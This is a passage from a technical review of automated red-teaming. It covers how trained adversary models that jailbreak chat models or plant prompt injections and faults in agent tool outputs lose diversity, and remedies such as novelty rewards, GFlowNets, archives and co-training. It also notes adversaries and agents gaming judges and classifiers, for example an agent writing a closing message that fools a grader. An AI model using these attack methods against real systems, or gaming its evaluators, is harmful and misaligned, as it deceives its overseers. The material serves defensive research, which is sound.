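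The mix of strategies also changed. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction, accounted for none of the untrained adversaries' 20 successes, 14.4% of successes in the first three updates and 63.2% in the last three. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed roughly the same pattern in an adversary from the same model family, but against a different target.

Run 3 shows why one measure isn't enough. By the end, its successes were spread over four strategies, none accounting for more than 32% of them. Yet its ADR was no better than in the other runs, presumably because the attacks within each strategy had grown more alike.

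Some of the decline in diversity comes from attacks getting longer. In two runs, they roughly doubled in length. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, ADR was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, which is a smaller loss. This comparison is rough because nearly all the late attacks in those two runs fell into the longest group. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing that diversity had fallen, so the final figures look a little more certain than they are.

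### Six possible causes

The first study couldn't show what caused the narrowing, because the adversary, the target and the measurements all changed together. Tava's second study, from the same month, separated them. He repeated the original training and ran two variants, one with the target frozen and one with the adversary's learning rate halved. He then checked six possible causes against the records.

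| Possible cause | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| The target adapts and leaves fewer attacks that work | The adversary narrowed sooner against a frozen target |
| Some attacks work better than others to begin with | Attacks close to earlier winners succeeded 10 to 15 points more often in all three versions |
| The reward makes successful attacks more common | Successful attacks were less varied than all attacks from the first update onwards |
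| Each update uses only a sample of the attacks | The sample was about as varied as the full set |
| A few very large updates push the adversary into a corner | Diversity still fell by 0.295 in the version with only small updates |
| The measure reacts to something else | Length explained part of the fall |

Freezing the target made the biggest difference early on. At iteration 12, the adversary's ADR was 0.496 against the frozen target and 0.891 in co-training. By iteration 24 the two had almost converged, at 0.519 and 0.552. Updating the target delayed the narrowing by about six iterations but didn't prevent it. With half the learning rate, ADR was 0.995 at iteration 12 and 0.705 at iteration 24, though that adversary was also less successful for most of the run.

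The early gap is probably smaller than it looks. The co-training version has the same set-up as the three runs of the first study, which had reached 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates, so 0.891 was an unusually good result. Averaging all four gives 0.763 and cuts the gap from about 0.40 to 0.27. The co-trained and frozen versions also differed by 0.16 at iteration 2, when their settings were still identical because the target had not yet been updated. Each version ran only once, so a difference of that size can be luck. The frozen run is still well below all four of the others, so a real delay is likely.

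The closest thing to an explanation for the narrowing is that attacks similar to earlier successes are more likely to succeed. Tava matched each new attack to the most similar one the adversary had written for the same request one iteration earlier. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one succeeded about 13 or 14 percentage points more often over iterations 2 to 12, whether or not the target was learning. Later in training, the advantage was between 10 and 14 points. An adversary that follows the reward will therefore keep writing attacks similar to those that worked before.

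The openings of the attacks narrowed in the same way. In co-training, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks over iterations 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% over iterations 21 to 24. Late in the run, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the rest 52%. This ten-point gap and the KL weight of 0.005 are the same as in the calendar example, and the common opening was approaching the near-total dominance that the formula predicts.

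The records fit the idea that the adversary shifts toward attacks that succeed and the reward amplifies that shift, but they don't establish it. The adversary may succeed more with the opening it uses most because it has practised it more. Tava never changed the reward to see whether the narrowing stopped, and didn't measure whether each update made particular successful attacks more likely.

A developer relying on word overlap or strategy labels alone would have missed the loss of variety. The overlap of three-word sequences barely changed in any version. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of strategies even became more balanced while the average distance between attacks of the same strategy fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

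### How far the findings carry

Both studies used a single judge to decide which attacks succeeded. If that judge too readily counts fiction as a success, an adversary would learn to write fiction whatever the target's real weaknesses were. Both studies also relied on one encoder, and Tava had no human check of the judge or the encoder.

Other adversaries have narrowed less. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model and found that its successful attacks were, on average, only slightly less diverse than those of the same model before training. The more successful versions also tended to be more diverse, the opposite of Tava's pattern over time. When Wallace and colleagues tried an early GPT-Red's attacks on other models, the attacks didn't always work, which suggests that GPT-Red had learned different attacks for different targets.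 Tava's adversaries each had one target, so this reason for keeping several approaches didn't apply to them.

All of these adversaries except GPT-Red attacked chat models. The arithmetic applies equally to tool outputs because it doesn't depend on what the text is for, but the speed and severity of the narrowing could easily differ. A calendar record has a fixed format and leaves little room for framing, so an emulator might narrow to one kind of fault rather than one style of writing. Different tasks also allow different faults, which could preserve some variety across a training set even if the emulator always made the same choice on each task. In Tava's experiments, however, attacks for different requests also grew more alike.

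### What a narrow adversary teaches an agent

An agent can only learn from the failures it encounters. If nearly every hostile calendar record contains an outdated time, the agent will learn to check meeting times against the inbox but may still trust addresses completely. It may not even learn to check times when more than four fifths of the attacks begin with the same four words, because it can avoid most of them by recognising those words, without learning what made the attacks dangerous.

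The results of Bullwinkel and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model against their 14B adversary and tested it on several sets of attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell by three quarters on HarmBench, from 18.8% to 4.7%. It fell by about two fifths, from 39.3% to 24.0%, on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts that people had used in the wild. They suggest that the adversary's narrow range may explain the weaker result on DAN. They also stopped training the target once the adversary's success levelled off, because they expected further training to fit the target more closely to the same few attacks.

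That explanation is plausible but untested, since the experiments didn't include a second model trained against a more varied adversary. A rival method lowered the DAN figure to 10.3%, but it differed in too many other ways to show whether the explanation is right.

Narrowing also makes the agent's progress harder to judge, because the attack success rate of the adversary it trained with could fall even if the agent has learned to handle only one trick.

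## What keeps a trained adversary varied?

If an adversary narrows because nothing rewards it for finding a new kind of failure, a developer could add such a reward. But it is hard to define "new" so that the adversary can't earn the reward by rewording a trap it already uses.

### Why varied wording isn't enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies on their adversary, which had come to present almost every request as part of a work of fiction. Both act on the entropy of its next-token distribution. This entropy is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one.

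The first remedy was an entropy bonus, a term in the training loss that favoured higher entropy whenever the average over an attack's first five tokens fell below 2. The bonus applied to the opening tokens because an attack's strategy takes shape there. The second remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), works without a bonus by estimating whether each token's update would raise or lower the entropy, then rescaling the two groups of updates so that their effects cancel.

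| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attacks that succeed | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (overlap in wording) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus increased variety slightly but lowered the success rate by ten points. The attacks now used documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as crime novels, but every one still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. When Bullwinkel and colleagues made the bonus 50% stronger, the adversary's output became incoherent. OPEFO kept the entropy stable but didn't change the dominant strategy.

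A little arithmetic shows why such methods can miss. Let $Y$ be the exact text of a tool output and $K$ the kind of fault it contains. The text determines the kind, so the entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(Y) = H(K) + H(Y \mid K).$$

Suppose one emulator writes only outdated meeting times, in eight equally likely phrasings. Its entropy is 3 bits, with 0 from the kind of fault and 3 from the phrasing. Another writes four equally likely kinds of fault, each in two equally likely phrasings. Its entropy is also 3 bits, with 2 from the kind of fault and 1 from the phrasing. Both earn the same entropy bonus, but if outdated times cause the most failures, the first earns a higher failure reward. The easiest way to earn both rewards is therefore to keep the most effective fault and vary its wording.

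### Rewarding novelty

A more direct approach is to reward the adversary for making each attack different from others. The main early experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now far out of date.

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, trained a GPT-2 model to write prompts that made a larger GPT-2 model produce toxic text. The reward included a diversity term, based on the distance between the embeddings of the prompts in each batch. With this term, 31% of the completions were toxic, compared with under 1% without adversarial prompts. Without it, the prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the completions were toxic. In a second experiment, the adversary had to make GPT-3 state falsehoods. Without the diversity term, it wrote exactly the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples. Even with the term, its prompts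 were still fairly narrow, mostly about American politics.

A comparison within one batch has no memory, so an adversary can write the same varied set of attacks in every batch. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, compared each attack with everything the adversary had written so far. Leaving out the KL penalty and a separate reward for new wording, their reward is roughly

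$$R(y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{H}} \cos\big(\phi(y), \phi(y')\big),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of past attacks, $\phi$ gives an attack's embedding, and $\lambda$ is the weight on novelty. They also tried a stronger KL penalty, more random sampling and an entropy bonus, but none of these alone matched the novelty rewards in both success and variety.

An adversary trained with novelty rewards, with only 137 million parameters, found 196 prompts to which Llama 2 Chat, a model with safety training, gave replies that a classifier rated toxic. Some of these ratings look like mistakes. In one case, the chatbot told a user that becoming a doctor wasn't realistic because the user was a language model, and the classifier gave this reply a 94% probability of being toxic. Novelty rewards can evidently lead an adversary to find the classifier's errors as well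 as the target model's weaknesses.

The weight $\lambda$ is also hard to set. In the earlier calendar example, the agent fails in 60% of runs with an outdated time and 50% with an outdated address. Let $p$ be the share of past outputs with an outdated time, and $s$ the similarity between outputs with different faults, while outputs with the same fault have a similarity of 1. The two faults then earn equal rewards when

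$$\lambda(1-s)(2p-1) = 0.1.$$

If the embeddings of the two faults have nothing in common, $s$ is 0, and a weight of 0.5 gives a mix of 60% times and 40% addresses. But calendar records are so alike as text that $s$ could easily be 0.95, and with any weight below 2 the emulator would then produce only outdated times. Changing the meeting's title would probably earn a larger novelty reward than changing the fault. The novelty reward should therefore compare the faults themselves, for example by noting which field is wrong and how.

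Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, pointed out that comparing each attack with all past attacks becomes less effective at detecting repetition as the history grows. Suppose an adversary has written 10,000 attacks and finds an unusual one whose average similarity to the rest is 0.1. If it repeats that attack 100 times, the average rises only to about 0.11, so the hundredth copy still looks novel. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each attack with only the 16 most similar past attacks, so after 16 copies the average similarity is 1 and the attack no longer counts as novel.

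They also changed the adversary's objective from maximising success to maximising novelty while keeping the average success score above a threshold. The training code raises the weight on success when the average is below the threshold and lowers it when the average is above. In the calendar example, a threshold of 55% would allow an even split between times and addresses, while a threshold of 58% would require at least 80% outdated times.

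Zhao and colleagues matched the success rates, so their comparison with earlier methods is fair. At about 87% success, the average embedding distance was 0.38 for their method and 0.36 for that of Hong and colleagues. For ordinary reinforcement learning, it was only 0.03 at 89% success. Most of the gain therefore came from having a novelty reward at all. The threshold helped against a more robust chat model, where the adversary with a threshold kept both success and variety, while the one with fixed weights lost much of its success.

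Novelty rewards have done poorly in later comparisons. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, ran the method of Hong and colleagues and found that the attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though the diversity scores had improved. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, ran the same method against two safety-trained chat models and found no successful attacks. Both groups were promoting rival methods and may not have tuned the older one well. Still, a developer probably shouldn't rely on a novelty reward alone.

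### Sampling in proportion to success

A novelty reward works against an objective that still favours the single best attack. Lee and colleagues replaced that objective. They trained the adversary as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a model that learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{R(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y R(y).$$

If outputs are sampled in proportion to reward, the outdated time, with a reward of 0.6, would make up 0.6/1.1 = 55% of them, and the outdated address, with a reward of 0.5, would make up 0.5/1.1 = 45%. Maximising the same rewards with a weak KL penalty would produce almost only outdated times.

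To train the adversary towards this target, Lee and colleagues minimise

$$\big(\log Z_\theta + \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log R(y)\big)^2,$$

where $Z_\theta$ is a number that the training run learns along with the model's weights. The loss is zero for every output only when the probabilities are exactly proportional to the rewards. If the model already writes an attack too often for its reward, the loss pushes its probability down, however successful the attack is.

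Under exact proportionality, the emulator would write mostly weak attacks, because they far outnumber strong ones. Suppose there are also 1,000 possible calendar records that each make the agent fail 1% of the time. Their rewards add up to 10, while those of the two good faults add up to 1.1, so the emulator would write a good fault only about 10% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore raise the success score to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a temperature, and multiply it by a term that favours natural language. At a temperature of 1, the split between the two good faults stays at 55 to 45. At 0.1 it becomes 86 to 14, and at 0.01 it is about 83 million to one, so the emulator again narrows to a single fault.

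In practice, they struggled to find a good temperature. Against Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model with safety training, the GFlowNet adversary succeeded in only 12% of attempts. They then added a second stage, in which they collected all the attacks written during training, kept those that passed thresholds for success and natural language, and trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them, weighting each equally. This adversary succeeded in 85% of attempts and remained varied. Like the threshold used by Zhao and colleagues, equal weighting gives no advantage to the slightly better of two attacks once both are good enough.

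Variety helps an adversary succeed against models it was not trained to attack. Lee and colleagues tried the same attacks on ten other chat models. An adversary trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had succeeded against Gemma-2b-it 98% of the time, using attacks that were nearly identical to one another, but it failed every time against nine of the ten. The two-stage adversary succeeded against all ten, in 23% to 77% of attempts depending on the model.

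Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, traced part of the trouble to $Z_\theta$, which a training run can't easily estimate because it is a sum over every possible text. They removed it by comparing two attacks at a time:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)} - \log\frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right)^2.$$

Both probabilities contain the same $Z$, so it cancels, and the ideal policy stays the same. Kwon and colleagues also ignore pairs whose rewards are so close that the difference could be noise, and give zero reward to attacks that contain very improbable strings of text. Without a restriction like this, their adversaries wrote gibberish that the toxicity classifier scored as mildly toxic.

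That last filter made the biggest difference. The adversary found 14 distinct attacks when trained with the original GFlowNet loss and a term that kept it close to a reference model. Replacing that term with the filter raised the number to 67. Comparing pairs then raised it to 108, and ignoring close pairs raised it to 121. When adapting the method to tool outputs, the validity check probably deserves as much effort as the loss.

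### Keeping the best example of each kind

A developer can also keep attacks varied by comparing each one only with others of its kind. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) does this with an archive, a grid in which each cell holds the best attack of one kind found so far. The grid comes from MAP-Elites, a 2015 quality-diversity search algorithm. In the safety experiments, one side of the grid lists categories of risk and the other styles of attack.

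*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) and *RainbowPlus* (2025) describe how the search fills the grid with the help of three language models:

1. The code picks an existing attack from the archive and a cell to fill.
2. A model called the mutator rewrites the attack to suit that cell.
3. The target model responds to the new attack.
4. A judge model decides whether the new attack is better than the one already in the cell, and the archive keeps the winner.

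For an emulator, the rows could be kinds of fault and the columns could be tools. An outdated meeting time that works 60% of the time would never replace an outdated address that works 50% of the time, because they would be in different cells. The grid can give a prompted emulator a memory of its successes, since it doesn't require changing any model's weights. An attack that works in one cell also gives the mutator a good starting point for another.

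Kwon and colleagues compared this method with several of the others. Each adversary made 1,024 attacks on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers then grouped the successful attacks by the similarity of their embeddings and counted the groups.

| Method | Successful attacks | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 92% | 3 |
| Novelty reward, after Hong and colleagues | 37% | 4 |
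| GFlowNet, after Lee and colleagues | 94% | 18 |
| Archive, after *Rainbow Teaming* | 66% | 33 |
| GFlowNet of Kwon and colleagues | 93% | 134 |

The third row seems to include only the first stage of Lee and colleagues' method, so it may understate what the method can do. The group counts also depend on the encoder and the cutoff.

A second test avoids that problem. Kwon and colleagues trained the target to refuse attacks found by one method, then attacked it with another. After the target was trained on the archive's attacks, 83% of the attacks from their own adversary still succeeded, but only 0.2% of the archive's attacks succeeded after it was trained on their adversary's. They attribute the difference to the archive's fixed grid, because attacks that stay within listed topics and styles are easy to block by training on the same list.

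An archive can only hold kinds of attack that somebody thought of beforehand. This limit matters less for tool faults than for persuasion, since a calendar record, for example, has a limited number of fields and each can go wrong in a limited number of ways. The quality of the attacks also depends on how well the mutator follows instructions, and the mutator doesn't get better at writing attacks.

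### Assigning the kind in advance

Beutel and colleagues combined a prompted model with a trained adversary. The prompted model first writes a long, varied list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging whether an attack achieved it. For example, one harmless goal is to make the agent urge the user to exercise every day, and the question is whether the reply does so. The adversary then trains on one goal at a time, starting with a simple example of an attack. The prompted model's own attacks hardly ever work, but this doesn't matter because the method uses that model only for variety.

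The adversary makes five attempts in a row at each goal and can see the earlier ones. The reward multiplies several scores, so an attack that scores near zero on any of them earns little. The first attempt has to succeed and stay fairly close to the example. Later attempts have to succeed and differ from the earlier ones, and all of them lose some reward if they are too long.

To measure whether two attempts differ in style rather than subject, Beutel and colleagues remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goal. They collect the embeddings of all the example attacks in a batch and use them to build a matrix $P$ that projects any embedding onto the directions in which the goals vary. The rest is

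$$\phi_{\text{style}}(y) = \phi(y) - \phi(y)P,$$

and the reward for attempt $T$ is 1 minus its greatest similarity to an earlier attempt, measured on these style embeddings.

This was tested on prompt injections in tool outputs, a task unusually close to that of an adversarial emulator. The adversaries were about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. The adversaries trained by adding injections to web-browsing results and were then tested on 1,102 new goals in the outputs of other tools.

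| Adversary | Success rate | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with a goal and an example | 2% | 0.78 |
| Trained with one attempt per goal | 32% | 0.56 |
| Trained with five attempts per goal | 42% | 0.50 |
| Trained with five attempts, rewarded for new styles | 35% | 0.62 |

Training raised the success rate from almost nothing but made the attacks somewhat less varied in style. Overall diversity fell only slightly, from 0.23 to between 0.20 and 0.21, because the goals kept the attacks different from one another. The three trained versions are harder to rank, since results varied considerably between runs.

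Their second experiment shows that an adversary can largely neglect its assigned goal when an easier failure earns much of the reward. The adversary had to elicit unsafe replies in a chat. Half of its success score came from achieving the assigned goal, and half came from any reply that a general moderation classifier flagged. The version with one attempt achieved its assigned goal 15% of the time, and the versions with five attempts only 3%, although 79% to 89% of attacks counted as successes by the general measure.

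The method would carry over to tool faults fairly simply. A developer, or a prompted model, would list fault types such as an outdated value, a missing field, a duplicate record and an incomplete list of results. For each training example, the code would pick a type $k$ and include it in the emulator's prompt. The reward could be

$$R_k(x,y) = F(x,y)\,V(x,y)\,M_k(y),$$

where $F$ is the agent's failure rate, $V$ is 1 if the output passes the validity check, and $M_k$ is 1 if the output contains the assigned fault. The last two are 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, an emulator that was told to write an outdated address would earn nothing for an outdated time.

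Including the fault type in the prompt fits well with GRPO, which compares only outputs written for the same prompt. Outdated addresses are then compared only with other outdated addresses. If one makes the agent fail in 50% of runs and another in 30%, training reinforces the first, even if an outdated time would have caused more failures than either. The developer decides how often each type appears, so a more successful type can't crowd out the rest.

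For many faults, ordinary code could check $M_k$ by comparing the output with the true record, which is more reliable than using a model to recognise an attack strategy. But the emulator could still repeat itself within a fault type, for example by always changing the meeting's start time and never its date. A novelty reward within each type might help. The list of faults also needs regular additions, since training wouldn't encourage the emulator to look for faults that aren't on it.

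### Training against many agents

These methods all change the adversary's objective or instructions, but Wallace and colleagues changed its opponents. In their preliminary experiments for GPT-Red, adversaries trained against a single target model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many models with different strengths encouraged the adversary to look for each model's particular weakness.

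This should work when agents have different weaknesses and the emulator can tell them apart. Suppose one agent fails in 60% of runs with an outdated time and 10% with an outdated address, and a second agent has the reverse rates. An emulator that always writes outdated times makes the agents fail 35% of the time on average. If it can identify the agent and choose the error to match, the average rises to 60%. But if both agents are most vulnerable to outdated times, the emulator's best policy is to write outdated times for both, even if it can tell them apart.

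The emulator also needs a way to tell the agents apart, which GPT-Red can do by testing drafts. An early version had trained against nine frozen models, and its attacks didn't always carry over from one model to another, so it had evidently learned to adapt to its opponent.

That result doesn't show that GPT-Red had several ways of attacking the same model. But Wallace and colleagues report that its attacks varied considerably even when it repeated the same task, and that a few examples or general guidance could steer it towards a particular strategy. These observations come from reading the attacks, not from a measurement. They are still encouraging because GPT-Red attacks modern tool-using agents, while most of the other evidence comes from small chat models.

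The comparison by Kwon and colleagues offers some further support. It included Jailbreak-R1, an 8-billion-parameter adversary trained across eight models. Only 7% of its attacks worked on the new target, but nearly every successful attack was distinct from the others.

A developer with only one agent could build a pool by running it on several underlying models. Rewriting the agent's instructions would be easier but may not help, because if the versions share a main weakness, the adversary would earn reward for the same trap against all of them.

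## What happens when the adversary and the agent are trained against each other?

Most of the adversaries described so far trained against agents that didn't change. In co-training, the agent learns from the adversary's attacks during the same run, so an attack that works now may stop working a few updates later. Ideally, each side keeps giving the other something new to learn. But the two can also cycle through the same strategies, or one can win so easily that both stop learning.

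### A game with two learners

Let $\phi$ be the agent's weights, $\theta$ the emulator's weights and $S(\phi,\theta)$ the agent's success rate when the two meet. In the simplest version of the game, the agent tries to raise $S$ and the emulator tries to lower it:

$$\max_\phi \min_\theta S(\phi,\theta).$$

Training the adversary and the agent against each other is a zero-sum game, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. In AgentSafeEvo, Wang and colleagues set the adversary's reward for each task to the negative of the agent's average reward.

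A drawback of zero-sum rewards is that the emulator gains from every failure, including one it causes by locking the user's whole account. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with chat models. An adversary can win a zero-sum game by getting the target to write gibberish, which reveals little about the target's safety. In the paper's system, AdvGame, the adversary rewrites both harmful and harmless requests. It succeeds if the target helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so getting the target to write gibberish doesn't count as success.

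*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARLAS, which trains a web agent against an adversary that plants instructions in web pages to make the agent leak made-up private data. If the agent leaks, the adversary gets 1 and the agent gets −1. If the agent completes its task, the rewards are reversed. If the task fails without a leak, both get −1. The paper calls this a zero-sum game, but the last rule means it isn't one, because both can lose. That rule is useful because the adversary gains nothing by merely breaking the page. It wouldn't suit an emulator that writes tool faults, though, because the emulator would be penalized for a fault that made the agent book the wrong taxi, which is a task failure without a leak.

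### A cycle with two faults

Suppose an agent has looked up the budget meeting and has time for only one more call before it must book the taxi. An email in the inbox says the meeting will start four hours later than planned but doesn't give a clock time. The emulator can return stale data (the old time, 10:00) or let the calendar call time out. The agent can recheck by reading the inbox or retry the calendar.

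If the calendar returned 10:00, the email tells the agent that the meeting is really at 14:00, while a second calendar call just returns 10:00 again. If the calendar timed out, a second call returns 14:00, while the email is useless without the original time. The agent's success rate is therefore:

| | Agent rechecks | Agent retries |
|---|---|---|
| Emulator returns stale data | 1 | 0 |
| Emulator times out | 0 | 1 |

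Suppose the agent and the emulator take turns training, each until it has found the best response to the other's current policy. If the agent starts out always retrying, the emulator learns to return stale data. The agent then learns to recheck, so the emulator switches to timeouts. In the fourth phase of training, the agent goes back to always retrying, the policy it started with.

Smaller updates don't help. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent rechecks and $q$ the probability that the emulator returns stale data, so that $S = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. If both sides continually adjust their probabilities in the direction that helps them most, then

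$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2q - 1, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = 1 - 2p,$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big[\big(p-\tfrac12\big)^2 + \big(q-\tfrac12\big)^2\Big] = 2\big(p-\tfrac12\big)(2q-1) + 2\big(q-\tfrac12\big)(1-2p) = 0.$$

The two policies stay at a constant distance from the even mix, $p = q = \tfrac12$, so they circle around it. The even mix is the game's equilibrium, the one point where neither side can do better by changing its own policy. At this equilibrium, the agent succeeds half of the time.

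Training against the average of past opponents does lead there. Game theorists call this procedure fictitious play. In each round, each side chooses the best response to everything the other has done so far, and in a tie it repeats its last choice. Starting with stale data and an agent that retries, the emulator's record looks like this just before each of its switches:

| Rounds so far | Share with stale data |
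|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 13 | 23% |
| 31 | 68% |
| 57 | 37% |
| 91 | 60% |
| 133 | 41% |
| 183 | 57% |

The share across all rounds so far swings less and less and settles at one half, but the emulator's current behavior does not settle. By round 183, it has returned stale data 50 times in a row, so a developer who kept only the latest version would have an emulator specialized in one fault.

Unlike the agent in the example, a real agent can see whether the calendar returned an answer or an error. It can recheck answers and retry after errors, and so succeed every time. But if it trains against only the latest emulator, and that emulator returns only stale data, an agent that has forgotten how to handle timeouts scores just as well. Against an even mix of old emulators, that agent succeeds half of the time, while an agent with both habits always succeeds. Rewarding agents for keeping both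 habits is probably the main benefit of training against old emulators.

### When one side wins too easily

As in a cold start, neither model learns anything if the agent defeats every attack or falls for all of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both sides start from scratch, the defending model comes to dominate. They explain that deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new attacks.

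Their remedy is to train the adversary alone before co-training, in which the two models take turns of ten steps each. They also use GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises each kind of reward separately before adding them up, so that no one kind dominates the total. To measure the effect of each part, they removed one at a time and ran every version three times for 300 steps. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the finished chat model on four sets of harmful prompts, with the standard deviation between runs.

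| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
| Adversary starts untrained | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |
| Turns of one step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |
| No GDPO | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |

Starting with an untrained adversary gave the worst average on all four sets, but there were only three runs. The gap of 10.3 points on WildJailbreak is about equal to its standard error, so it could easily be luck, and the gap on HarmBench is about twice its standard error. The wide spread between runs may matter more in practice. A developer who starts with an untrained adversary might get a safe model or a rather unsafe one, and would have to run the training several times to find out.

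Other systems train the adversary by imitation before co-training. ARLAS collects 10,000 episodes from larger models, keeps those in which the agent or the adversary reached its goal, and trains both sides on them. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does the same for an adversary that can plant several injections during one task and revise them in response to the agent's reactions. Against an untrained agent, this adversary succeeded 38.8% of the time before training, 49.6% after imitation and 65.7% after co-training.

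An adversary can also be too strong for the agent. This may have happened to Hashmi and colleagues' web agent, which did slightly worse after the first adversarial round and then recovered, but the drop was small enough to be noise.

Researchers disagree about whether the adversary and the agent should take turns training. Paulus and colleagues consider alternation inefficient and potentially unstable, so they update both models at every step. Liu et al. (2025) also train both roles continuously in Self-RedTeam, arguing that taking turns leaves adversaries overfitted to obsolete weaknesses while defenders lag behind new ones. In the ablation above, turns of ten steps did slightly better than turns of one, but the difference is well within the noise.

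### Telling progress from a cycle

Wallace and colleagues train GPT-Red alongside a pool of agents that are also learning. At each iteration, the code picks a task and one agent from the pool. After GPT-Red's final attack on that agent, the code checks whether the attack reached its goal and whether the agent finished the user's task, then updates both models. The two models' rewards usually aren't exact opposites, since an agent can resist an attack and still fail the task.

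To study how this works over time, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments in which the adversary had to make a model break its developer's instructions. The attack success rate repeatedly rose when the adversary discovered a new strategy and fell when the agent learned to resist it. Simple attacks appeared early, and more complex ones only later in training.

Wallace and colleagues call these dynamics healthy, but the calendar example would produce a similar curve even though neither model made progress. A success rate measured against the current opponent can't distinguish progress from cycling. A better test is to save copies of both models throughout training and play old copies against new ones. If the models were cycling, the newest emulator would do worse than an older one against some of the saved agents. GPT-Red's later versions were almost always better than its earlier ones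 against every saved agent, so the adversary was adding to its skills.

ARLAS reports a test of this kind with two copies of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, trained for 15 rounds after the imitation stage. The table shows how often each version of the adversary made each version of the agent leak data on new web tasks.

| Adversary | Untrained agent | Agent after imitation | Agent after round 5 | Agent after round 10 | Agent after round 15 |
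|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2% | 6% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| After imitation | 16% | 22% | 16% | 13% | 11% |
| After round 5 | 29% | 30% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| After round 10 | 44% | 45% | 41% | 31% | 25% |
| After round 15 | 55% | 53% | 45% | 42% | 37% |

Both the agent and the adversary improve during training, but the adversary improves faster. When the two come from the same stage of training, the adversary's success rate rises from 2% to 37%. The agent improves despite this rise, since the final adversary succeeds against 55% of the untrained agent's attempts but only 37% of the final agent's.

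The result was less encouraging with a second model, Qwen3 14B, which was harder to fool from the start. Its final adversary made the untrained agent leak data 12% of the time and the final agent 17% of the time. Although the adversary had learned something, training apparently hadn't made the agent more resistant.

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether a co-trained adversary produces a better agent than a prompted one. They trained agents against three kinds of adversary: a frozen prompted model, a frozen prompted model that could test its drafts on the agent, and an adversary that learned alongside the agent. They measured how well the agents resisted new chat messages that tried to override the developer's instructions. Agents trained against the co-trained adversary improved fastest and became the most robust. Their robustness rose fairly steadily despite the swings in the training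 curve.

This is good evidence for training the adversary but weaker evidence for training both sides at once, because the comparison doesn't include an adversary that was trained first and then frozen. The test also used chat messages, so the benefit could be larger or smaller for tool outputs.

### Adapting to one opponent

An adversary can become very good at beating one particular agent without becoming much better in general. Wallace and colleagues trained adversaries against agents that didn't learn. These adversaries did well mainly against the agent they had trained with, and were more likely to settle on a few strategies. They give no figures for this, but it fits the earlier evidence that Tava's adversary narrowed sooner against a frozen target and Self-RedTeam's used fewer tactics when it trained alone.

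An adversary and an agent that train only against each other can still specialise in each other. Zhang and colleagues point out that their adversary and agent started from the same base model, so an adversary from another family might find weaknesses that theirs missed. Self-RedTeam goes further and uses one set of weights for both roles. Paulus and colleagues object that this mixes opposing goals and can lead the adversary to stop writing harmful attacks. They also argue that a model that writes attacks when suitably prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

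Both sides may also adapt to the judge. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 scored the target's replies for harm, and a target could have evaded the scoring by switching languages. Their code therefore sets the target's reward to zero if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin. An agent that trains with an emulator could find similar shortcuts, such as a closing message that leads the judge to score a taxi booking as correct whether or not it was.

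### Was GRPO to blame?

Paulus and colleagues tried GRPO in AdvGame and found it unstable. The rewards fluctuated widely, and the defending model's reward declined later in training. They preferred direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a judge picks the better of two outputs and training makes it more likely relative to the other.

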